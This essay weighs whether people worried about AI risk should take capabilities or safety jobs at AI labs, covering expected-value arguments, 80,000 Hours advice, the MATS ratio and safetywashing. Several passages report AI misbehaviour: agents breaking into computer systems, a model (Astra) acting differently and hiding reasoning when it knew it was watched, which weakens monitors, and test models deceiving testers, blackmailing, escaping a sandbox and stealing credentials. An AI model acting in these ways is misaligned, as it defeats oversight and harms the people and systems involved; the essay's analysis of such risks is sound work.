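The hardest case for someone in a safety-only role is a model the lab would hold back without their work. Suppose a lab has built an agent that would carry out a million tasks a day for customers. In one task out of 10,000, it breaks into a computer system, so releasing it would mean 100 break-ins a day. The lab's managers hesitate to release it. A researcher who has refused all capabilities work then builds a monitor that stops 90 of the 100, and the managers release the agent.

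If they would have released the agent anyway, she has prevented 90 break-ins a day, but if they would have held it back, her work has led to ten a day. She can't be sure which is true, so let *p* be the probability that they would have released it without the monitor. The expected number of break-ins a day is 100*p* without her work and 10 with it, so she reduces the expected harm if *p* is more than 10 per cent. In general, *p* has to exceed the share of break-ins that the monitor misses.

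OpenAI's recent decisions suggest that *p* is neither close to zero nor close to one. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* describes how the company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and test Astra, a new model that was extremely good at hacking. The testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. However, The Jerusalem Post reports that OpenAI said in late September it had held back an even more powerful model.

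The monitor's miss rate is also uncertain. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. If the agent behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching, a monitor that catches 90 per cent of break-ins in a test might catch only half in use, and *p* would then have to exceed 50 per cent.

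Holding a model back doesn't remove the danger. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test. If the lab in the example also runs 200,000 tasks a day on its own computers, it can expect 20 break-ins a day from those tasks, and a monitor that catches 90 per cent would stop 18 of them. Even if the lab would never have released the agent without the researcher, her work would reduce the daily total from 20 to 12, made up of the two the monitor would miss inside the lab and the ten it would miss among customers. She would prefer the lab to use the monitor internally and still hold the agent back, which would leave only two, but that isn't her decision.

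The release also brings in money, which the lab can spend on training the next model. If it does, her work has sped up capabilities, even though it didn't itself make any model more capable. This may outweigh everything in the calculation so far, because a few break-ins a day matter far less than a system that could kill everyone arriving a month sooner.

She has therefore refused to make the agent more capable but has still helped the lab put it into use. Someone who cares only about results can accept this if the good she does is large enough. Someone who follows a rule against taking part will find it much harder to accept, because her work persuaded the managers to go ahead.

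She could choose work that is more likely to stop a release than to permit one, such as testing for dangerous abilities. But a lab can use a passed test to justify a release, just as it can use a monitor. Before taking the job, she might therefore ask which results would make the lab hold a model back and who decides. Even if the answer is good, the lab may later change it. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

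## The case for taking a capabilities role

Safety researchers at a lab depend on colleagues who make its models stronger, and some of those colleagues also fear that AI could kill everyone. Drake Thomas did independent alignment research before he joined Anthropic, where he was working on pretraining in October 2024. In a later online discussion, he wrote that he works on capabilities there because he thinks this reduces existential risk on net. He gave a chance of around 25 per cent that it is "a horrible mistake and immensely harmful for the world". He thought capabilities work at other labs was probably quite bad for the world, so his case depends on which lab builds the models. Others defend capabilities work more broadly, because people can learn from it or gain influence through it.

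### A careful company at the frontier

If a careful company trains one of the strongest models, competitors and governments have to pay attention to it. Competitors may feel pressure to copy its safety rules, and officials drafting a law may ask what it thinks is feasible. A company well behind the frontier could adopt the same rules and go unnoticed. People in capabilities roles who keep the careful company at the frontier therefore help its rules influence competitors and governments.

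In September 2026, Dario Amodei urged the industry to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed greater caution, according to The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) adds that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embed outside evaluators in the company. Altman and Musk would probably have ignored the head of a company with a weak model. But Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that Coxon's public resignation prompted Amodei and other chief executives to call for a slowdown. Coxon's influence came partly from his capabilities work, but he used it by resigning.

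A lab's leaders also decide how to use their political influence. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, co-founded Leading the Future, a political fund that, according to Texas Public Radio, campaigns against people who advocate regulation. An engineer who joins OpenAI to give cautious people a voice also adds to Brockman's standing.

If a careful company needs to be at the frontier to have influence, it also has a reason to keep pace with its rivals, whatever they do. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon complained that people use an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster. If falling behind always seems worse than going on, the company will never conclude that it should stop.

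Expert 11 in the 80,000 Hours collection thinks the danger depends mainly on whether the first few labs to build transformative AI can deal with each other in good faith, so that they can agree on rules and stop more reckless labs from forming. In Expert 11's view, a capabilities job is justified if an employee can honestly lower by 1 per cent one lab's estimate of the probability that another lab would turn on it after building transformative AI first. A contribution a tenth as large might not be enough. Expert 11 advises people who can't judge whether they are having this effect to stay out of capabilities research altogether, which probably excludes most junior applicants.

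### Models to study and people in the right posts

Some safety methods need strong models. In debate, for example, two models argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them, so researchers can learn little about the method from models that argue badly. Someone in a capabilities role can say that they are helping to build the models safety researchers need, rather than leaving that uncomfortable work to others.

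This argument was more convincing in 2022 than it is now. "AI could kill all humans" (Financial Express) describes controlled experiments in which models deceived their testers and used blackmail. In another, a model broke out of a simulated test environment, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure. Safety researchers already have plenty of dangerous behaviour to study, though some problems may appear only in stronger models. Expert 9 in the 80,000 Hours collection had already called people who speed up progress for the sake of such research "extremely irresponsible".

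Expert 8 thinks much of the benefit of safety researchers comes from their influence on colleagues and organisations, and relatively little from their own results. Engineers outside safety will have to put important safety findings into practice, so it helps if some of them understand the danger. Expert 8 also expects some subjects that now look like capabilities research, such as how models handle unfamiliar inputs or keep learning after training, to become central to safety. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was also once a marginal part of the field.

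Expert 9 agrees that much promising alignment work also advances capabilities, but says that capabilities work rarely helps alignment, and then only by accident. Even if Expert 8 is right, the argument supports spreading worried people across many subjects, and does little to justify a job making pretraining cheaper.

People in senior technical posts can act directly on their safety concerns. A head of pretraining who thinks a training run is dangerous can delay it or insist on tests halfway through, while a safety researcher would have to persuade the head of pretraining to do so. For this reason, Expert 4 would lean towards a capabilities role for someone very senior who will lobby for work on existential risk, but against one for a junior person with the same plan.

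Outsiders cannot easily tell how much senior staff achieve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay published on 6 September that internal results had made him more confident that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. OpenAI had begun training its next, stronger model nine days earlier. Nobody has said publicly what part Pachocki played in the decision to begin training.

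Expert 10 suggests that more ordinary employees can gain influence by spending at least 95 per cent of their working time doing their job well, because managers take criticism from a high performer more seriously. They would spend the rest acting as part of the company's "conscience", asking about its decisions and objecting when they are uncomfortable. At least 38 hours of a 40-hour week would therefore go to making the company's models more capable. Expert 10 thinks this can still be worthwhile because one engineer adds little to the speed of progress. Expert 8 compares adding one worried person to the field with adding one author to the roughly 6,000 who attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. Expert 9 objects that a few top researchers account for a large share of progress, so the average is a poor guide for anyone exceptionally good.

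### Learning now, helping later

Expert 1 and 80,000 Hours both think that what junior employees learn probably outweighs the harm they do, even if capabilities work is fairly harmful. Expert 1 makes an exception for jobs such as raising money for a lab or creating excitement about its results, which may speed up capabilities a great deal but teach little useful for safety work. Expert 4 also favours taking a capabilities role to learn, provided that the person keeps friends who worry about the risk and continues to read about it, to avoid drifting towards colleagues' views.

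The skills are useful only if there is time to use them. Suppose two years of capabilities work would make someone twice as productive at safety research afterwards. If AGI is *T* years away, they can do the equivalent of 2(*T* − 2) years of safety research by taking the capabilities job first, or *T* years by starting at once. Taking the job first therefore produces more research only if *T* is more than four. With ten years left, it produces 16 years' worth instead of ten. But Coxon fears that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which is little more than three years away. On that timetable, someone choosing between the two should start safety research now, even if they aren't very good at it yet.

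Expert 1 gave this advice at least three years ago, so someone starting today has less time to use the training. The calculation also leaves out any harm from the two years of capabilities work.

### A 25 per cent chance of a horrible mistake

Whether Thomas should do the work depends on his 25 per cent chance of being wrong, how much good he does if he is right, and how much harm he does if he is wrong. If his work lowers the chance of extinction by *g* when he is right and raises it by *h* when he is wrong, the expected reduction is 0.75*g* − 0.25*h*, which is positive only if *h* is less than three times *g*. So someone who thinks a mistake would be "immensely harmful" can expect the work to reduce the risk only if they also expect to do a great deal of good if they are right.

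For example, let *g* be two in a million and *h* three in a million. The work then lowers the chance of extinction by 0.75 in a million on average, saving about 6,000 expected lives in a population of eight billion. If *h* is nine in a million instead, the work raises the chance by the same amount, causing about 6,000 expected deaths. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, does the same multiplication for mathematicians who work on AI safety, and finds that cutting the risk by 0.1 per cent would save more than eight million expected lives. With so many lives at stake, even a tiny change in the risk matters, and it matters equally in either direction.

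The formula also assumes that the work does good whenever it isn't a mistake. If there is a 50 per cent chance that it does good and a 25 per cent chance that it makes no difference, *h* has to be less than twice *g*.

Even if the expected benefit of a capabilities job is positive, another job might be better. In the first example, a safety job that cut the risk by one in a million would save about 8,000 lives, so Thomas should prefer it to capabilities work, which would save 6,000. He had done alignment research before, so he had that alternative. Gowers describes a more drastic career change. Just after receiving a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety.

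The expected benefit also depends on whether Thomas would find out that he was wrong. Suppose he plans to stay for four years, but would discover a mistake after one year and leave. If the harm builds up evenly, *h* falls from three in a million to 0.75 in a million, and the expected benefit rises to about 10,500 lives. Someone with his doubts should therefore decide in advance what evidence would make them leave. But leaving can't undo what they have already contributed, and if their colleagues rely on the same reasoning, they may all be making the same mistake.

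Coxon would set a much higher standard. In his resignation thread, which Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* reproduces in Croatian, he argued that anyone who tries to solve alignment in a hurry should first be extraordinarily sure that there is no better way forward. By that standard, being 75 per cent sure isn't enough. A defender of Thomas's choice could reply that refusing might also be a horrible mistake if it helped a less careful company take the lead. But people usually expect more certainty from someone who wants to do something dangerous than from someone who declines to.

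### The overhang argument

An overhang is a gap between what companies could do quickly and what they are doing now. For example, a company might be able to spend $10 billion on training a model but spend only $10 million because its directors see AI as a minor business. If a striking result changed their minds and they increased the spending a thousandfold within two years, the company's models might go from harmless to dangerous in one or two steps.

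If the company had raised its spending gradually, it would have built many intermediate models. Researchers could have tested alignment methods on each, and legislators would have had some warning. Expert 6 calls the gap a "spending overhang", and capabilities work that attracts money early would help close it.

Companies have closed much of this gap since Expert 6 wrote. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* reports that the four companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77 per cent this year, from $410 billion to $725 billion. Much of this pays for AI data centres. At that growth rate, the total would reach about $12.6 trillion a year in five more years, more than a third of what the US economy produces. Companies can still spend more, but they cannot increase their spending another thousandfold.

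The argument therefore gives an engineer little reason to take a capabilities job in late 2026. The world has had several years with increasingly capable models, and people have learned from them. But this happened because AI became a huge business, and there is no longer a large unused budget that one more engineer could help spend sooner.

A sudden jump in AI capabilities could now come from software. If AI systems take over more of the research and find a much better training method, a company could apply it within weeks to chips it already owns. The jump might be larger the more chips the company has, so the spending on chips that removed one source of sudden jumps may have created another. METR's finding that AI was behind most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic makes this more plausible, even though people still direct the research there.

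Some capabilities work increases the risk of a sudden jump in what AI can do. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was developing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast, according to his statement in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Such chips let a company train a much stronger model without spending more, so someone worried about a sudden jump has a reason to refuse this work too.

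The same reasoning can count against a pause. If a lab stops training for a year while new chips keep going into its data centres, its next model may be a much bigger step than usual. But even if the lab catches up completely, it only reaches the point it would have reached without the pause. Researchers lose the chance to learn from the models in between, but gain a year to work on the ones they have. A pause that also covered new chips would make the jump smaller.

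### What a delay would cost

Other people take capabilities jobs because they think the risk of extinction is small and delaying AI would do a lot of harm. Texas Public Radio describes the "effective accelerationists", who want to speed AI up because they expect it to bring medical advances, higher living standards and machines that do dangerous or unpleasant jobs. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with similar views, argued in a 2023 essay that fears of extinction are overblown. If they are right, an engineer who refuses to improve a model is delaying treatments and wealth that people need now.

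About 61 million people die each year, or roughly 0.77 per cent of everyone alive. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, someone who counts only people alive today should accept a year's delay only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.77 percentage points. If AI would prevent a tenth of the deaths, the threshold falls to 0.077 points. At that lower threshold, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent could accept a delay that removed a hundredth of the risk, but someone who puts it at 0.05 per cent should reject the delay even if it removed the risk completely.

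The threshold is much lower for anyone who also cares about future generations. Even for someone who doesn't, a habit of accepting such risks would be dangerous. If humanity took a 0.77 per cent chance of extinction every year to avoid delay, it would probably not survive a century. Accelerationists can reply that the gamble ends once advanced AI is safely in use. But they also need to show that the benefits require general-purpose systems rather than the narrower kind Nate Soares favours.

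### Whether anyone knows the risk

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) argues that nobody can give a reliable figure for the risk. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from earlier crashes among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can use theory and thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones happen, but no comparable theory covers technological progress or the loss of control over AI. On this view, forecasters can only guess, and they have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" to make their guesses more credible than anyone else's.

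The essay, first published in 2024 as *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, cites a tournament in late 2022 in which AI experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecaster at 0.38 per cent. A good record on other questions doesn't show which group to trust on this one. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million event. With one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart reliably.

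People who make this case also suspect that estimates of catastrophic risk mostly reflect what people believed before they joined the debate. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives some reason to doubt this, because sceptical and worried forecasters named evidence that would change their minds. For example, the worried group would worry less if neither METR nor a similar group found by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

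Surveys are a weaker reply. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This is good evidence that the fear isn't just marketing by the labs. But Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that these researchers can share a bias, since many entered the field because they already believed that AI would change the world.

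The 0.38 per cent estimate is as much a guess as the 3 per cent one, however, and a lack of reliable estimates doesn't make the risk small. The Indian Express argues that someone can reject the prediction and still take precautions. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor call the warnings of extinction sincere but wrong. They think AI mainly amplifies existing dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes much of their wider view, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it well enough without solving alignment.

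Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using estimates of extinction risk in public policy, and accept that they may help private decision makers. An engineer with a job offer is a private decision maker, and has to choose without a reliable figure. But Thomas's 25 per cent is also a guess, and nobody has measured *g* or *h*. Anyone who dismisses the extinction estimates for lack of evidence should be just as doubtful of a calculation that capabilities work saves lives.

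## The norm against capabilities work and how it is enforced

The view that nobody should take a capabilities job is common in the AI safety community, and an engineer who is offered one may well have friends who hold it. The community grew up around effective altruism and the rationalist movement, whose members want to reason better and gather on the discussion site LessWrong. Effective altruists have a similar site, the EA Forum.

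No one person seems to have started this norm. Several contributors to the 80,000 Hours collection already held it in October 2022. Nate Soares stated it more plainly in spring 2023, when he asked everyone pushing the frontier of AI capabilities to stop and called such work "highly anti-social". He described his request as an occasional reminder, so he evidently expected readers to know the view already.

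Soares was addressing people who advance the frontier directly and for its own sake. He exempted alignment researchers who regret that their work sometimes makes models more capable. He wanted people to stop only until someone understands how to build AGI safely, because he thinks humanity must build it eventually. He suggested that until then they could study how current models work, preferably alongside others who promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities.

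Readers asked about borderline cases. One, who was struggling to find a safety job outside the United States, asked whether the request ruled out front-end work at OpenAI, infrastructure work at a company somewhat behind the frontier, a job at a hedge fund that invests in AI, or ordinary engineering at Google. Someone answered that building products on existing AI was fine, but doing front-end or infrastructure work for a company that advances capabilities was not. On this view, the employer matters more than the task. The rule is workable but slightly odd, because a start-up that builds its product on OpenAI's models also pays OpenAI.

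Another reader asked about research that gives other people ideas. ARC Evals, now called METR, had tested whether GPT-4 could act on its own, and its published results may have inspired AutoGPT, an early AI agent. The reader guessed that this had sped up AI progress by a few weeks at most, while the tests had done a lot of good. Soares replied that he might weigh some of these cases differently, but his request was not aimed at them.

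One critic thought this exemption made the request pointless, because everyone who read it would see themselves as the regretful exception. Others replied that plenty of people see no harm in faster progress, and that the request could still influence some readers even if it gave others an excuse. The critic has a point, because people who reject the premise will ignore the request, and many who accept it can call their work alignment. The request applies most clearly to people who share the fear but do frontier research because they enjoy it or because it pays well. Drake Thomas is harder to place, since his pretraining work at Anthropic advances the frontier directly, but he does it because he thinks it reduces the risk.

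### Career advice and job listings

A careers advice organisation such as 80,000 Hours can steer people towards other jobs as well as ask them to stop working on capabilities. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, asked a few hundred people who already worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had shaped their careers. One in five named 80,000 Hours among their four main influences without prompting, according to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a 2026 post by one of the funder's grantmakers. Because of how the funder chose the respondents, the result shows how much influence 80,000 Hours has within that community, but not among engineers in general.

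As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours advises against work if one of its primary effects is to speed up progress towards transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society). It calls the rule "pretty reasonable" but not always decisive. It thinks most jobs at a frontier lab mainly help the company succeed and so speed up AI, and it also tells readers to avoid non-research jobs in marketing, sales, fundraising, human resources and operations unless they trust the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about it.

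80,000 Hours wrote in the original June 2023 version of its review *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* that many lab roles had high potential to reduce the risk. It decided to revise the review in May 2024, as senior safety staff were leaving OpenAI, and changed "many" to "some" in the version published that August. It has changed the text little since then, and in September 2026 the review still described the leading companies as they were in the summer of 2024.

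80,000 Hours also runs a job board, and some readers thought it was sending people to the companies that the review warned about. In July 2024 the forum user Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that OpenAI no longer deserved free help with recruitment. The company had promised a fifth of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems smarter than people, but had provided far less. It had also pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, some of them secret. Raemon also cited Helen Toner, a former director of OpenAI, who said that Sam Altman had not been honest with the board.

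Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, replied within two hours. He too had lost confidence that OpenAI would put existential safety first, and he had already cut the board's OpenAI listings down to information security and direct safety work. But he did not see a listing as an endorsement of the company. He argued that even if OpenAI were reckless, the world would be better off if nobody stole its models.

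They then argued about an advertisement for researchers on OpenAI's Alignment Science team, which sought, among other things, people keen to "push the frontiers of what state-of-the-art language models can accomplish". Raemon thought there was a 60 per cent chance that this was really a capabilities job with token attention to alignment. Barnes thought the team's description made its purpose clear, and he did not expect it to be an outright lie. He said he would reconsider a team that published no relevant safety research within about a year, or that changed its stated goal to put less emphasis on safety.

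Outsiders can apply Barnes's test, since they can read a team's papers even though they can't see how its members spend their days. But the test is slow, and a person who took the job on his advice could spend a year improving OpenAI's products before the job board dropped the listing. Raemon proposed listing nothing from OpenAI, including security jobs, until its leaders made a significant sacrifice to regain trust. That would have kept readers out of good jobs as well as bad ones.

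Some people were angry at 80,000 Hours itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* called it irresponsible to send people to OpenAI without warning them how the company treated its employees. One organiser in the AI safety community considered telling people not to trust 80,000 Hours until it added warnings. Barnes conceded that the note on the listings needed to be more concrete. The campaign did not get OpenAI removed from the job board, and 80,000 Hours had made most of its cuts to OpenAI's listings before Raemon's post.

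### Mechanize and the loss of standing

In April 2025, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, to found a company called Mechanize. They planned to build simulated workplaces where AI agents could practise whole jobs, and tests to score the agents. They wanted to automate the entire economy. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025), an article in *Fortune*, describes the public reaction. Much of it concerned Epoch. Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (2025) reports fears that Mechanize would damage Epoch's reputation, and mentions a sarcastic comment by one of Epoch's directors.

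Mechanize's founders wanted to supply the environments others need to train better agents, rather than train frontier models themselves. Their critics were probably nearer the truth about the risk of this than 80,000 Hours' 2024 review, which might make it look fairly harmless. The review treats work done after pretraining as less likely to speed up transformative AI, but labs have since gained a great deal from reinforcement learning in environments like these.

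On the EA Forum, critics felt that people who had built their reputations with money meant for AI safety were now using those reputations to accelerate AI. Some wanted organisations to hire people who shared their values. One person asked whether a non-profit whose views change should offer unspent grants back to its donors, but did not claim that Epoch owed anyone money.

Others defended the founders, saying that Epoch had set out to understand AI rather than take a position on its safety, and that the founders had long been open about doubting the arguments that AI would cause human extinction. If so, they had not betrayed anyone, though they might still be wrong. Another commenter pointed out that very ambitious start-ups are common and usually fail, so this one would probably not affect how soon AGI arrives.

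In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu answered their critics in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complaining that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text to reply to. Seven months of criticism had not changed their minds, which is unsurprising, because people who think the danger is small lose little when those who think it is large disapprove of them. Public criticism is more likely to work on people who share the fear and want to keep their friends, and on organisations, such as Epoch, that depend on the community's trust.

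### Money and the MATS alumni

Funders can enforce the norm through their grants as well as by criticising. A grantmaking team at Coefficient Giving gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, and it supports both 80,000 Hours and MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers under experienced mentors. A small number of people therefore have a lot of influence over who enters the field. Some concluded from Mechanize that funders should assess the whole organisation, not only the project it proposes.

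MATS tries to discourage applicants who mainly want a career in AI. Its co-director explains (Kidd 2023, *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*) that it pays much less than an industry internship, requires background knowledge of AI safety, and asks applicants difficult questions about the subject. It also advertises mostly where people who worry about the risk will see it. Kidd adds that most of its trainees would have worked in AI anyway.

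In the discussion under Soares's request, someone proposed using money much more broadly, with alignment organisations hiring as many people as possible to keep them out of capabilities research. Another reader objected that paying people not to do capabilities work would give more people a reason to threaten to do it.

One rough measure of how well MATS's approach works is the ratio of alumni employed in safety roles to those in capabilities roles. Someone from MATS, almost certainly Kidd, put it at eight to one in the comments on the grantmaker's post. The programme had 446 alumni by about the start of 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Kidd. If all of them worked in one role or the other, about 50 would be working on capabilities. The real number is presumably lower, since some alumni do neither.

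According to the same comment, a programme would do as much good as harm if it produced one new safety researcher for about every 100 new capabilities researchers, all of median ability. The commenter allows that a ratio of one to ten "isn't crazy". In 2023, Kidd had estimated that one extra MATS trainee working on safety was worth five to ten capabilities researchers, partly on the grounds that most capabilities researchers did pointless things such as image generation.

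With eight new safety researchers for each new capabilities researcher, MATS does more good than harm if one capabilities researcher does less than eight times as much harm as one safety researcher does good. At the commenter's break-even ratio, one safety researcher does as much good as 100 capabilities researchers do harm, so the good is 800 times the harm. Even at one to ten, it is 80 times the harm. But nobody has measured the good or the harm, and the estimate comes from someone who runs the programme. If Remmelt Ellen is right that safety researchers at the labs do harm on average, many of the alumni counted as doing good are doing harm.

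MATS also picks unusually able people, and one who made a major advance in training methods could do far more harm than a median researcher. There is some sign that the balance between safety and capabilities jobs has become less favourable. Another commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* calculated from an earlier analysis of MATS alumni that about one had gone into capabilities for every 33 in safety jobs. That figure and the later one may differ because they count different things, or because alumni moved into capabilities later in their careers.

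### Worried founders

Another commenter on the grantmaker's post wrote that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came, loosely speaking, out of efforts to get people working on existential risk. The commenter thought those efforts had probably done much more harm than good so far if the three companies are counted among their results, but was not sure they should be.

Concern about AI risk partly motivated some of the founders of all three companies. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's founders were seven OpenAI employees who left in 2021, partly because they held different views on safety, according to 80,000 Hours. The community's warnings had persuaded able people that AGI was possible and that it mattered enormously who built it, and some of them concluded that they should build it first.

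The grantmaker replied that anyone who blames the movement for the labs should also credit it for everything else that came of it, including most of the people now working on catastrophic risk. She thinks that without the movement, the world would have faced the same dangers a little later and much less prepared. Another participant agreed that the benefits had to count, but found it quite plausible that the movement's overall effect was still negative.

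A single founder can do more to speed up AI than hundreds of ordinary engineers, so a community that keeps its members out of junior jobs but sends one person off to start a lab has failed by its own standard. Anthropic's founders could have claimed Soares's exemption in good faith, because they believed they were doing safety work that needed frontier models.

### Objections to the norm

If everyone who fears AI avoids capabilities teams, the people who don't fear it will keep building models, and nobody on those teams will object when a training run looks dangerous. The most worried people also face the most pressure to leave, though they are the ones one would most want to stay. Junior people also face a shortage of safety jobs.

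Defenders of the norm can answer that it does not completely cut anyone off from the labs. Soares's version allows safety research, and Raemon wanted to keep intellectual and diplomatic relations with OpenAI while withdrawing help with recruitment. Hundreds of AI employees signed the July letter calling for a slowdown, so the labs still have worried staff. But this reply is stronger for safety teams than for pretraining teams, which would have no worried people left if everyone followed the norm.

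The norm also gives people a reason to hide what they do. A researcher who wants to improve a model's performance will meet less criticism if the project is called alignment, and a lab will attract more idealistic applicants if it advertises the job that way. Raemon suspected OpenAI of doing so. People may hide their opinions as well. During the Mechanize dispute, Jaime Sevilla, who heads Epoch, said he supported faster AI development, partly because it might come in time to help his older relatives. Critics attacked him for putting his family first. One participant suspected that they really objected to his saying it openly, since many people who want to slow AI down also want to for their families' sake.

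Defenders of the norm can say that people will be tempted to claim any exception to a rule, and that the work should therefore be judged by its content rather than its label. Barnes's test does this for published research. Work inside a lab is much harder to judge this way, which is why both sides of the job-board dispute had to guess from an advertisement. The exchange about Sevilla is more worrying, because people will share their reasons less often if they are attacked for doing so.

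Another complaint is that Anthropic and OpenAI are treated unequally. Raemon wanted 80,000 Hours to stop listing jobs at OpenAI. He personally opposed listing Anthropic's jobs too, but thought the case for that was less clear. Ellen's *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* shows that he had objected to both companies' listings in the same letter. Readers may also suspect a conflict of interest, because Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. This connection, which 80,000 Hours discloses, does not prove that the advice is biased.

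People who treat the companies differently can cite the companies' conduct. OpenAI broke a public promise to its safety team and silenced former staff, and at the time of the review AI Lab Watch, a site that compares the labs' safety practices, gave Anthropic its highest score. That is a good reason to prefer Anthropic for a safety job, where much depends on whether managers keep their word, but it doesn't do much to excuse pretraining work there, because a cheaper training method brings AGI closer whichever company finds it. Anyone defending that exception has to believe that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, and Soares's request contains no exemption on those grounds.

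### What is left of it in 2026

People in the community still generally disapprove of frontier research done for its own sake. 80,000 Hours still had its rule of thumb on its site in September 2026. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* wrote that if recent recruitment efforts sent few new people to the labs, that would be "a plus not a minus".

However, the disapproval has less force than it had in 2023. The grantmaker expects her programmes to speed up AI much less in future than they may have in the past, because so much money and talent now goes into AI without the safety community's help. If she is right, one more engineer at a lab matters less, and so does enforcing the norm against that engineer. Her funder's surveys of people in promising careers included employees of AI labs.

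80,000 Hours now also addresses people who already work at the labs, including in research and engineering. Its *What should you do next?* tells them that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon" and offers advice on how to use it, but does not ask them to resign. Its examples include some current OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities and won commitments from it. It also praises two people for work they did after leaving the labs: Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project.

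## Can safety work be separated from capabilities work?

A researcher who accepts only safety work can still make models more capable. Suppose she wants a medical chatbot to stop inventing drug doses, so she trains it to check each answer against a reference book. The chatbot then makes fewer dangerous mistakes, but it also does better in medical exams, because checking helps there too.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general capability, such as accuracy or reasoning on typical tasks, that comes as a side effect of safety research. Capabilities work can also have side effects on safety. Pretraining makes a model more accurate but can also make it harder to fool, and an agent that understands the world better is less likely to break things by accident. But a more capable model can do more damage if it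 goes wrong or someone misuses it, so Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the overall effect of capability on safety to be mixed.

They therefore want safety researchers to aim for differential progress, which means advancing safety more than they advance capabilities. They propose that researchers report each new method's effect on a safety goal, such as how well a model notices inputs unlike anything in its training data, and its effect on a stand-in for general capability, such as accuracy at recognising images. The most cautious researchers would look for methods that leave the capability measure almost unchanged. Such methods exist for at least one safety goal, noticing unusual inputs. More accurate models tend to be better at this, but some methods improve it with hardly any gain in accuracy.

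The two measurements have no common unit, however. Suppose researchers need ten more years to solve alignment and a dangerous system is eight years away, leaving them two years short. A project that saves a year of alignment research and brings the dangerous system half a year closer cuts the shortfall to a year and a half. If it brings the system a year and a half closer, the shortfall grows to two and a half years, even though researchers can truthfully report a gain in safety. Nobody knows how to convert benchmark points into years, so the measurements can show that a project has a side effect but not whether the gain in safety is worth it.

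### How closely safety scores follow capability

A safety score is of little use if the test really measures capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2024) examines how often this happens. The title refers to presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety.

They first collected the scores of 27 base models, which have only been pretrained, and 26 chat models, which have been trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. The scores came from 12 capability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning, and formed a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled each column to have an average of zero and a variance of one, so that no benchmark would count for more just because its scores were more spread out.

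They then reduced each row to one number with principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. The capability score of model *i* is the sum of *w*<sub>j</sub>*B*<sub>ij</sub> over all 12 benchmarks, where *B*<sub>ij</sub> is the model's rescaled score on benchmark *j* and *w*<sub>j</sub> is that benchmark's weight. Models that are good at one of these tests are usually good at the others, so the capability score is much like an average. It captured about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models and 78 per cent among the base models.

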